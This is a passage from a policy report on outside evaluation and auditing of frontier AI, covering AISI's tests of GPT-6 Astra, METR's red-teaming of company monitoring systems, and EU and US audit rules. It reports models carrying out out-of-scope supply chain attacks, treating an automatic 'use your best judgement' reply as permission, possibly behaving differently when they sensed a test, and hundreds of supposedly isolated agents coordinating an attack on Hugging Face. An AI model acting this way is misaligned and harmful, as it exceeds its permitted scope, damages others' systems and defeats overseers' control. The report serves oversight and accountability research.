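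The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a more alarming result from GPT-6 Astra when it ran the model through a simulated security test with the cyber classifiers, which normally block attacks, switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), in 29.2% of runs Astra completed an out-of-scope supply chain attack, which tampers with software that other people's systems rely on. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

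Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have realised it was in a simulation and acted differently as a result, but AISI thought the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation too.

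AISI tested Astra before its public release but reported the results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the rollout began. Some of the findings were public earlier. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding described independent tests in which the model had exceeded its instructions. AISI also gives developers feedback privately, so OpenAI may well have known the main results before the launch.

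OpenAI said at the launch that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. It cited a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its programming tool. AISI's result does not necessarily contradict this, because a model can behave better than its predecessor in everyday programming and worse in a security test that invites it to attack something. But a customer who read only OpenAI's claim would have had little reason to expect the behaviour AISI observed.

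OpenAI restricted Astra's release, but its own tests had given it reason to do so before AISI reported. In August, OpenAI had scaled up testing of its safeguards because of preliminary internal results. Fortune (2026), which reported the limited release on 1 September, also cited internal evaluations. AISI's findings may have influenced the details, but the public evidence does not show that they did.

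Other outsiders measured what Astra could do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large gains on easy, medium and hard tasks that involved attacking real software and hardware, but the model solved none in the top difficulty category.

AISI's next results followed the same pattern. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, one of which cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI published the result on 1 December. OpenAI had released the model two weeks earlier, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

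Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that nobody was defending the network during the test, that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and that AISI had again tested them without safeguards. OpenAI replied that AISI had used a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter protection.

OpenAI could therefore accept every number in AISI's reports and still argue that the remaining risk was low.

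The findings were still useful to people other than the developer. AISI shared the Zero Energy result with the prime minister before publishing it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their defences. The centre regarded any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

### Assessors inside the companies

METR and Redwood Research have examined safeguards from inside the companies. In March 2026, METR's David Rein spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor and contain its AI agents. METR noted in its Frontier Risk Report that an Anthropic employee had initiated the project. Rein had substantial access to internal systems, and Anthropic's staff answered his questions.

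METR (2026) reported that Rein had found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had since repaired. None of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report. These repairs are better evidence of outside influence than the Apollo case, because the vulnerabilities were new and Anthropic would presumably have left them open for longer if Rein had not found them.

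The work was not directly related to a release, since Opus 4.6 was already on sale and Rein was studying how Anthropic protects itself from its own agents. METR and Redwood's later three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring was similar. It also found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of publications.

On their earlier visit to OpenAI, in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood spent six days investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. METR wrote in its August 2026 report that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The public learned much more about the incident from the investigation than it could have from a test of a finished model.

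It is harder to say what OpenAI did because of the investigation. By the start of September it had deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the attack, according to Fortune. OpenAI had also paused a large training run, which it restarted on 28 August after adding new safety and security requirements. It would probably have done some of this without outside investigators, because its agents had broken into another firm's servers.

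More access does not always make an assessment better. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The investigators at OpenAI had a similar problem and handed much of their reading to unreliable AI agents.

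Chiodo also worries that embedded assessors become friends with the staff and find it hard to criticise them. An assessor who tests a model from an employee's account might also see somewhat better behaviour than a customer would. Krywko reports that Transluce researchers found that models gave slightly more cautious answers when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee.

### The release OpenAI called off

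In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report citing The Wall Street Journal. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* also linked the suspension to doubts about whether existing safeguards would be enough for newer models.

AISI had found a similar fault in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released and kept on the market. OpenAI may take its own evidence more seriously than an outsider's, but there are other possible reasons for the different outcomes. The fault in GPT-6.1 may have been worse, or harder for safeguards to contain. Cancelling an upgrade was also less disruptive than withdrawing a flagship model that customers were already using. And AISI's work on the earlier model may have helped OpenAI's staff recognise the problem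 in the later one, in which case AISI's findings contributed to the decision to cancel it.

Internal testers have advantages unrelated to bias. They see a model months before launch, when there is still time to change it, and they can repeat a test as often as they like. They also report to the people who make the decision. When an outsider's result arrives a few days before launch, acting on it requires a much more disruptive change of plan.

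The cancellation did not hold OpenAI back for long. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the report that it had shelved GPT-6.1.

### What the record can show

No outside private assessor is publicly known to have stopped the release of a frontier model. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 began with a finding by researchers at Amazon, but the model was already on sale, and a government had to force the suspension.

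No private assessor in the cases above publicly objected to the version of a model that the developer then released, so these cases do not prove that developers ignore outsiders. Apollo objected to an early version, which Anthropic changed. METR broadly agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.6, and it did not think that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached OpenAI's highest risk level for self-improvement. The cases therefore provide very little evidence of what would happen after a clear "no".

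There are also too few cases to show how often outside findings stop a release. Outsiders tested four of the models discussed here before release: Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If outside findings stopped 30% of releases, four models in a row would still get through about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). This calculation also treats the four as a random sample, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

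Developers and assessors choose what to publish, so the published cases are not a random sample. If an assessor privately persuaded a company to abandon a model, there would be no system card and perhaps no public trace. The record could therefore be missing the cases in which outsiders had the most influence.

The public record could also be missing cases in which a developer ignored a serious warning. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had some power to block METR's reports. Neither seems to have used it to suppress a conclusion, but METR could say so publicly only because the companies allowed the reports to appear. The terms have improved in some cases. The companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve the industry-wide version, although METR said even this project was not designed to provide robust accountability.

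Buck Shlegeris says that when METR and AISI test models for dangerous capabilities, the assessor, rather than the company, withholds some of the facts. This protects the tests but makes it harder for readers to judge whether a developer was right to disregard a result.

The effect of an outside assessment is hard to measure, mainly because nobody can observe what the developer would have done without it. Anthropic might have repaired Opus 4 anyway. Conversely, a developer that expects outside testing may fix faults beforehand, so the assessors find nothing and appear to have had no effect.

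Outside influence is easiest to see when an assessor finds something the company did not know about and the company then changes it. Anthropic repaired vulnerabilities that Rein had discovered, and rewrote parts of a risk report that METR had criticised. These were changes to safeguards or documents. To make the effect on release decisions visible, a developer could record its planned launch date and safeguards before receiving an outside report, then publish them with the final decision. If the company had planned to launch on 1 March with no restrictions but launched on 1 April to vetted customers only, readers would at least know that something had led it to change its plan.

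## The duty to consult assessors and give reasons in the European Union

A developer that follows the European Union's Code of Practice tells a public authority how it decided to release a model, and whether and how outside evaluators' findings informed the decision. The developer still decides whether to release the model, but the authority can ask questions, test the model itself and, if necessary, have it taken off the European market.

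### A law and a voluntary code

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to the European Commission's summary, developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the rules apply from August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office can enforce them only from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones.

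The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, and the Commission appointed independent experts to draft it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the chapter on safety and security. Alexander Zacherl, one of the drafters, reproduces the whole text in an unofficial copy, *Code of Practice* (2025).

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls the Code an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance with the Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Developers that have not signed have the same duties under the Act but must demonstrate compliance in another way.

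A signatory to the Code that skipped an outside evaluation without a valid excuse would presumably have to explain how else it had evaluated the model properly, although breaking a commitment does not automatically breach the Act. Following the Code is also not conclusive evidence that a developer has complied with the Act.

### The dispute over compulsory evaluation

The Act requires developers to evaluate their models but does not require them to use outside evaluators. Its preamble mentions internal testing and independent external testing as alternatives. While the experts were drafting the Code, technology companies and their trade associations objected that compulsory outside evaluation would go beyond the law, burden developers and put trade secrets at risk. Supporters in universities and civil society replied that a developer has too much at stake to be the only judge of its own model.

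The legal objection has some merit, because a code meant to help companies comply with a law should not add new obligations. However, the Act also calls for evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and several leading developers already used outside testers. A developer that considers the requirement excessive can decline to sign the Code, although this freedom matters less if the AI Office treats the Code as the normal standard.

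The final Code addresses several practical objections. Because evaluators are scarce, it excuses a developer from outside evaluation if the developer searches properly and finds no qualified evaluator. To protect trade secrets, evaluators must have information-security procedures and agree to keep commercial information confidential. Developers do not need a new outside evaluation for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier one.

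Delay is harder to avoid. The Code suggests 20 business days for most evaluations, and four weeks is a long time for companies that release new models every few months. An evaluator could start on an unfinished version but would then have to check whether the results still held for the final one.

The drafters wrote that they had faced "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but did not say whether outside evaluation was one of them. The requirement they settled on has two exceptions.

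### Setting the limits

Before testing the model, the developer writes down how much risk it will accept. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, it defines measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developer also explains how it uses the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and why this method works. It may choose other criteria for some risks, but tiers are compulsory for four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

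The developer must also leave a safety margin. Suppose it considers a model too dangerous if 30% of novices can complete a certain laboratory task with the model's help, and tests show 28%. The testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability, users may find a way round its safeguards, or a later update may make it more capable. With a margin of five percentage points, the model would fail. The Code requires the margin to reflect all these uncertainties but does not fix its size.

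The developer describes the criteria in a framework, which it must approve at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework must also explain whether and how governments and other outsiders can influence a release. These requirements make the developer's standard easier to examine, but the developer still sets it. The Code does not set the public limit on acceptable risk that Newman and colleagues wanted.

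### Bringing in the evaluators

Independent external evaluators then test the model in addition to the developer's own staff. Appendix 3.5 allows a developer to go without them in two cases:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one with regard to the risk in question. It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences, and the developer must know of no other change that could materially increase the risk.
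- The developer searched early and still failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a suitable search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The first exception is sensible for minor updates, but the developer decides whether it applies, and a new dangerous tendency that nobody has noticed would not prevent its use. To compare its model with a rival's, a developer would need to know in detail how the rival's model works and what safeguards it has, and it rarely knows this about a closed model. The second exception could help a developer that offers terms no serious evaluator would accept. The developer has to justify its use of either exception to the AI Office.

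Under the definition in Zacherl, "independent external" evaluators have "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" or on its subsidiaries or associates. They must also be "otherwise free from the Signatory's control in reaching conclusions and/or making recommendations". This freedom includes contractual safeguards and a suitable conflict-of-interest policy.

The definition excludes an evaluator that the developer owns, but not necessarily one that it pays. The Code sets no threshold for dependence, though a firm that earns 80% of its income from a developer surely depends on it and one that earns 2% hardly does. The developer may also choose its own evaluator, as the factories in Gujarat did, and only has to explain the choice.

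Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators must get adequate access to the model, which can include its internal computations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also get relevant information, such as past test results, and enough computing power to repeat their tests.

The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods, so a shorter test may still be adequate. But to defend SecureBio's four days with Astra, OpenAI, which has signed the Code, would have to argue that the narrower task needed less time or that other evaluators had made up for the short test. The AI Office can ask for this justification because a developer must report what access and resources its evaluators received, or have the evaluators report this directly.

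### Deciding and explaining

Under Measure 4.2, the developer may release the model only if the developer itself has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the release or withholding the model, and then assess the risks again. The rule also covers developing and using a model, so it can apply before any customer has access.

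The developer explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires three things:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold;
- a description of how the developer made the decision, including whether and how input from independent external evaluators informed it.

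Under Measure 7.4, the developer also supplies any available reports from its external evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow and provided the evaluators keep control over publication. Supplying a report does not mean the developer agrees with it.

The AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, which is usually too late to discuss the launch. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the developer's reasons but need not include the evaluators' reports. For up to three weeks, the AI Office may therefore have only the developer's account of what the evaluators found.

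A developer need only publish a summary of the Model Report, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards. The Code gives evaluators no right to see how the developer answered their findings.

### A disagreement over biological risk

Suppose a developer's framework has a tier for models that at least double the share of novices who can complete a difficult laboratory task. In the developer's own trial, the share rises from 20% to 32%, a factor of 1.6. An outside laboratory with more experience bringing out a model's abilities finds a rise from 20% to 46%, a factor of 2.3, and reports that the model has reached the tier. The developer replies that filters in the finished product blocked 190 of 200 attempts to get help with the task. It considers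 the remaining risk acceptable and wants to launch the following week.

The Code requires the developer to take the outside result into account because it is part of the evidence about the risk. The developer cannot rely on its own lower figure alone, since the safety margin has to allow for its staff having brought out too little of the model's ability. If the developer accepts that the model has reached the tier, its framework should already describe the safeguards that tier requires. The developer must also test the filters against people trying to defeat them. In the Model Report, it must include both trials, justify the release and explain how the evaluator's input informed the decision.

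The Code permits the developer to launch anyway, without the evaluator's agreement or the AI Office's permission, and without waiting for a second opinion. The developer may also conclude that the outside trial was flawed, perhaps because the novices had better equipment than those in the developer's own trial.

The Code does not specify which trial should count for more, how large the margin should be, how much remaining risk is too much, or how fully the developer must answer the evaluator. The developer might write only that it had considered the report and found its filters sufficient, which would give the AI Office very little to check.

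A better answer would deal with users who keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the filters, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times succeeds with a probability of

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The developer might respond that it closes an account after three blocked requests, which lowers the figure to 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14 per account, and that it checks the identity of anyone opening a new one. The AI Office could test each part of this argument and might find, for example, that the identity checks are easy to fool.

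The evaluator can do little if the answer does not satisfy it. The Code explicitly protects outsiders who study a model after its release. The developer must not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. These protections are in the provisions on monitoring models already on the market, so an evaluator who objects before a launch would depend heavily on its contract for the right to warn the public in time.

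The developer must therefore consider the evaluator's findings and give reasons, but it owes those reasons to the AI Office. Their effect depends largely on how the AI Office uses them.

### The Commission's powers

The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, may also warn the AI Office through a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert can lead the AI Office to investigate, but it does not stop a release.

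Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The evaluation may investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel, or check whether a developer is following the law if the developer's documents are not enough to tell. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code.

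*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how such evaluations work. The access can include the model's weights and everything available to the developer's employees, which is much more than OpenAI's embedded assessors had. The Commission may require the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests.

The Commission chooses the experts, and may draw them from the scientific panel or a standing list. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides whether the objection is justified, so the developer no longer controls who tests its model. The checks on ties to developers could make experts hard to find, because many experienced evaluators have recently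 worked for one. The regulation does not automatically exclude these evaluators, so the Commission will have to weigh their experience against their ties.

According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Where necessary and appropriate, it may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office can discuss the problem with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

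A developer can be fined for ignoring these measures, even though the Act calls them requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the maximum fine for ignoring an information request or obstructing an evaluation as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher amount applies, and the limit is the same for refusing to carry out a requested measure. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than California's $1 million per violation.

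The Commission can also act faster, including before a launch. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. Under the European Commission regulation, it needs only a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act and does not have to open formal proceedings first. The regulation sets no maximum length for such an order, which could therefore amount to a hold or a veto, depending on its terms. Articles 92 and 93 of the Act do not mention interim measures, so a developer might ask a court whether the Commission was entitled to create this power by regulation.

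In the biological example, the AI Office could request the data from both trials and have its own experts repeat them. The Commission could then ask the developer to strengthen the filters or limit the release to vetted customers. An urgent order would be harder to justify. The developer consulted an evaluator, left a margin and gave reasons, so the Commission could not easily point to a missing step. It would have to argue that the safeguards were too weak to fulfil the duty to reduce systemic risk, and neither the Act nor the Code gives a number for how strong they must be.

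The Commission also needs to know about the problem in time. The Model Report may arrive on launch day, so the Commission could often prevent a release only if the panel, an evaluator or an employee had already warned it. It then needs enough specialists to judge the warning. In July 2025, the safety chapter's drafters praised the AI Office's staff but said there were too few of them. They wanted 100 people in the Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole.

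### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August.

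One set of requests concerned safety, security, monitoring models after release and independent external evaluations. The Commission did not name the companies, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president in charge of technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. A second set, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data.

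The Commission took a firmer tone after OpenAI's agents repeatedly acted outside their permitted limits. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

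As of early December 2026, there was no public record of the Commission evaluating a frontier model under Article 92 or restricting one, or of the scientific panel issuing an alert. The panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

The AI Office is still working out what it should expect of outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the Office held on their qualifications and independence. The Office also sought expert advice on embedded evaluations through the Commission's *Call for participants*. The answers to its August requests could show how much time developers give their evaluators and how often they rely on the two exceptions. But the Act protects confidential business information,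 so the public may never see those answers.

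## The duty to be audited in the United States

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The law is about the company as a whole, while the EU's Code of Practice makes a developer justify each release. California and New York require developers only to disclose how far they involved outsiders.

An evaluator might test a model's biological skills to learn how dangerous the model is, while an auditor checks whether the developer ran the tests it promised, whether the right managers saw the results, and whether the safeguards it describes in public exist. The auditor reports whether the developer kept to a standard, not whether it should sell the model.

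### What an audit opinion can do

A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting rules and usually gives one of three opinions:

- An unqualified opinion means that the accounts are fair in every important respect.
- A qualified opinion means that they are fair except for a particular problem, such as a warehouse whose contents the auditor could not check.
- An adverse opinion means that the errors are so serious and widespread that the accounts as a whole are misleading.

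A company may keep operating after an adverse opinion, and investors may still buy its shares. The auditor does not decide the consequences, but they can be severe because lenders and regulators rely on the opinion. Many loan agreements require accounts with an unqualified opinion, so a borrower without one may have to repay the loan early. The Securities and Exchange Commission generally does not accept accounts with an adverse opinion from listed companies.

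A company that loses money every month can receive an unqualified opinion if its accounts show the losses correctly, so the opinion is not a recommendation. An AI developer could likewise pass an audit while selling a dangerous model, provided it had followed its own rules and described them accurately.

### Five state laws and a pledge

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 cover nearly the same companies. A "frontier developer" trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

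| Measure | Who is covered | What the outsider examines | Who receives the result | What an adverse result does to a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Whatever the developer asks | The developer; the public gets the developer's summary | Nothing |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Whatever the developer asks | The developer; the public gets the developer's summary | Nothing |
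| SB 315 (Illinois, audits from 2028) | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework | The developer; the public and the state get a redacted copy | Nothing directly, but the state can seek a fine |
| SB 813 (California) | AI auditors that seek official recognition | Controls needed to comply with state law | Left to the auditor and its client | Nothing, but an audit can count as evidence in court |
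| AB 1405 (California, registration from 2029) | Anyone who sells certain AI audits | The systems of the company that hires the auditor | The audited company | Nothing |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | The company's safety practices | Left to the company | Nothing |

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a transparency report. The report summarises the developer's risk assessments and states how far third-party evaluators were involved, but the developer can lawfully report that it used none. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, confirms that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit.

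*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Public bodies can then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better laws. This is a sensible way to begin when nobody knows which rules would work. But a developer's summary is weak evidence of what an outsider found, and SB 53 does not require anyone independent to check the summary.

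Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act required a third-party audit, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026.

The amending bill (New York State Assembly, 2026) requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. The developer must also send a new office in the Department of Financial Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. The office therefore learns something about models not yet on the market, but only from the developer.

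### The annual audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The bill passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

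The auditor checks whether the developer has published a framework, followed it, and issued the required reports. It must have experience working with experts in frontier AI safety. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment may not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest". NPR reported that Accenture, which is to place evaluators inside Anthropic, also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. Illinois would have to decide whether such a partnership disqualifies an auditor.

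The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority to enforce the rules;
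- the audit's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The audit provisions do not entitle either of them to the full report. This is a weakness because the developer initially decides what counts as a trade secret or a security risk, although it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can.

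An adverse report does not stop a release. If a developer violates the Act, for example by breaking its own framework, the attorney general can sue for a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. An audit could make the attorney general's case much easier to prove, since the auditor will have described the deviation in writing. It could also expose a false claim of compliance, which the Act prohibits unless the developer made the claim reasonably and in good faith.

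The fines are small for companies of this size. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $3 million in a little over two days. A developer can also be fined for not having an audit, but a thorough audit might cost more than the first fine.

From 2027, another provision, which looks more like a licence, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The statement covers matters such as the company's addresses, owners and contacts, not its safety record. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

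### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about the people who carry out audits. Neither requires a frontier developer to hire one.

SB 813, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 2028 to develop criteria for recognising expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Applicants must explain which tests and methods they plan to use. The agency can consider removing an organisation's recognition for conflicts of interest, poor documentation or lax cybersecurity. Recognised organisations report annually to the agency and the legislature on their methods and funding, but not on what they found at each developer.

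The law explicitly does not make an audit a condition of developing or deploying AI, so the auditor has no control over the product. But if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under one of the recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could use an audit to help show that it had been careful, and a victim could presumably use the audit's criticisms to argue the opposite.

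AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits it covers from 2029, with some exemptions for accountants. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate the auditor, remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general.

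A registered auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have prohibited auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. Without that waiting period, an auditor can still hope that a favourable report will lead to a job.

California will thus regulate auditors without requiring its frontier developers to hire them, while Illinois will require developers to hire auditors but will not license those auditors. The two approaches may eventually converge. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the California laws were a first step towards audit requirements. DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia has ordered a study of verification organisations and that a federal discussion draft would license them.

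### The White House Accord

The companies could act on the accord of 29 September 2026 without waiting until 2028, when Illinois' audit requirement begins. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to have an outsider assess their safety practices.

The pledge, as quoted by NPR, lets a company choose an "auditor or evaluator". An evaluator who tests one model for two weeks does a different job from an auditor who examines how the company approves all its releases, but a company could claim to have kept the pledge with either. The accord gives the government no legal power to punish the company or delay a release if the result is bad.

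Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. He wants laws to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. Illinois meets part of this demand by requiring an audit and giving the auditor a right to information, but it does not require an outsider to test any model.

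### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* are meant to show readers how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Usual length | Access the auditor needs | What the auditor could claim | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; selected documents; some interviews | "In three weeks, we found no evidence that this system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks" | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden models; deliberate concealment |
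| AAL-2: moderate | Months | Some access to the inner workings of key systems; training and test records; records of release decisions; interviews across the company | "We repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for this model" | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3: high | Several years | Full access to all models; detailed records of computing use; authority to examine any decision or system | "No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size" | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several organisations |
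| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; checks of the hardware; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | "The company complies with the agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat" | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A higher AAL means more confidence in the audit's conclusion, but it doesn't mean the company is safer. For example, an AAL-3 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

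At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the developer's word for anything they can't check in a short test. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. AAL-3 adds continuous monitoring to catch changes in the model or its safeguards that would make an earlier conclusion wrong. AAL-4 draws on arms control, where each side has to assume that the other may cheat.

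The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, it projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year, but that AAL-3 might take until early 2027 and AAL-4 until late 2027, even with significant investment. It estimates rough costs of $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million audit costs 0.2% of revenue. The shortage of qualified auditors is probably a bigger obstacle than the price.

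*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as the standards for financial audits allow. This would reduce a developer's incentive to withhold information from an assessor and then dismiss its opinion as uninformed.

Illinois does not specify an assurance level. Its auditors are entitled to see internal documents and must assess internal controls, which resembles the company-wide part of AAL-2, but they need not repeat any of the developer's tests. One auditor could read test records for two weeks and another could spend six months rerunning the tests, and both could report that the developer had "substantially complied". Readers would have to compare the auditors' methods to see the difference, and the developer may redact parts of the section describing those methods.

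### Compliance without safety

Financial audits apply accounting rules that come from outside the company, but in Illinois the developer writes much of the standard for its own audit. The Act lists ten topics that the developer's framework must address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but does not set any thresholds.

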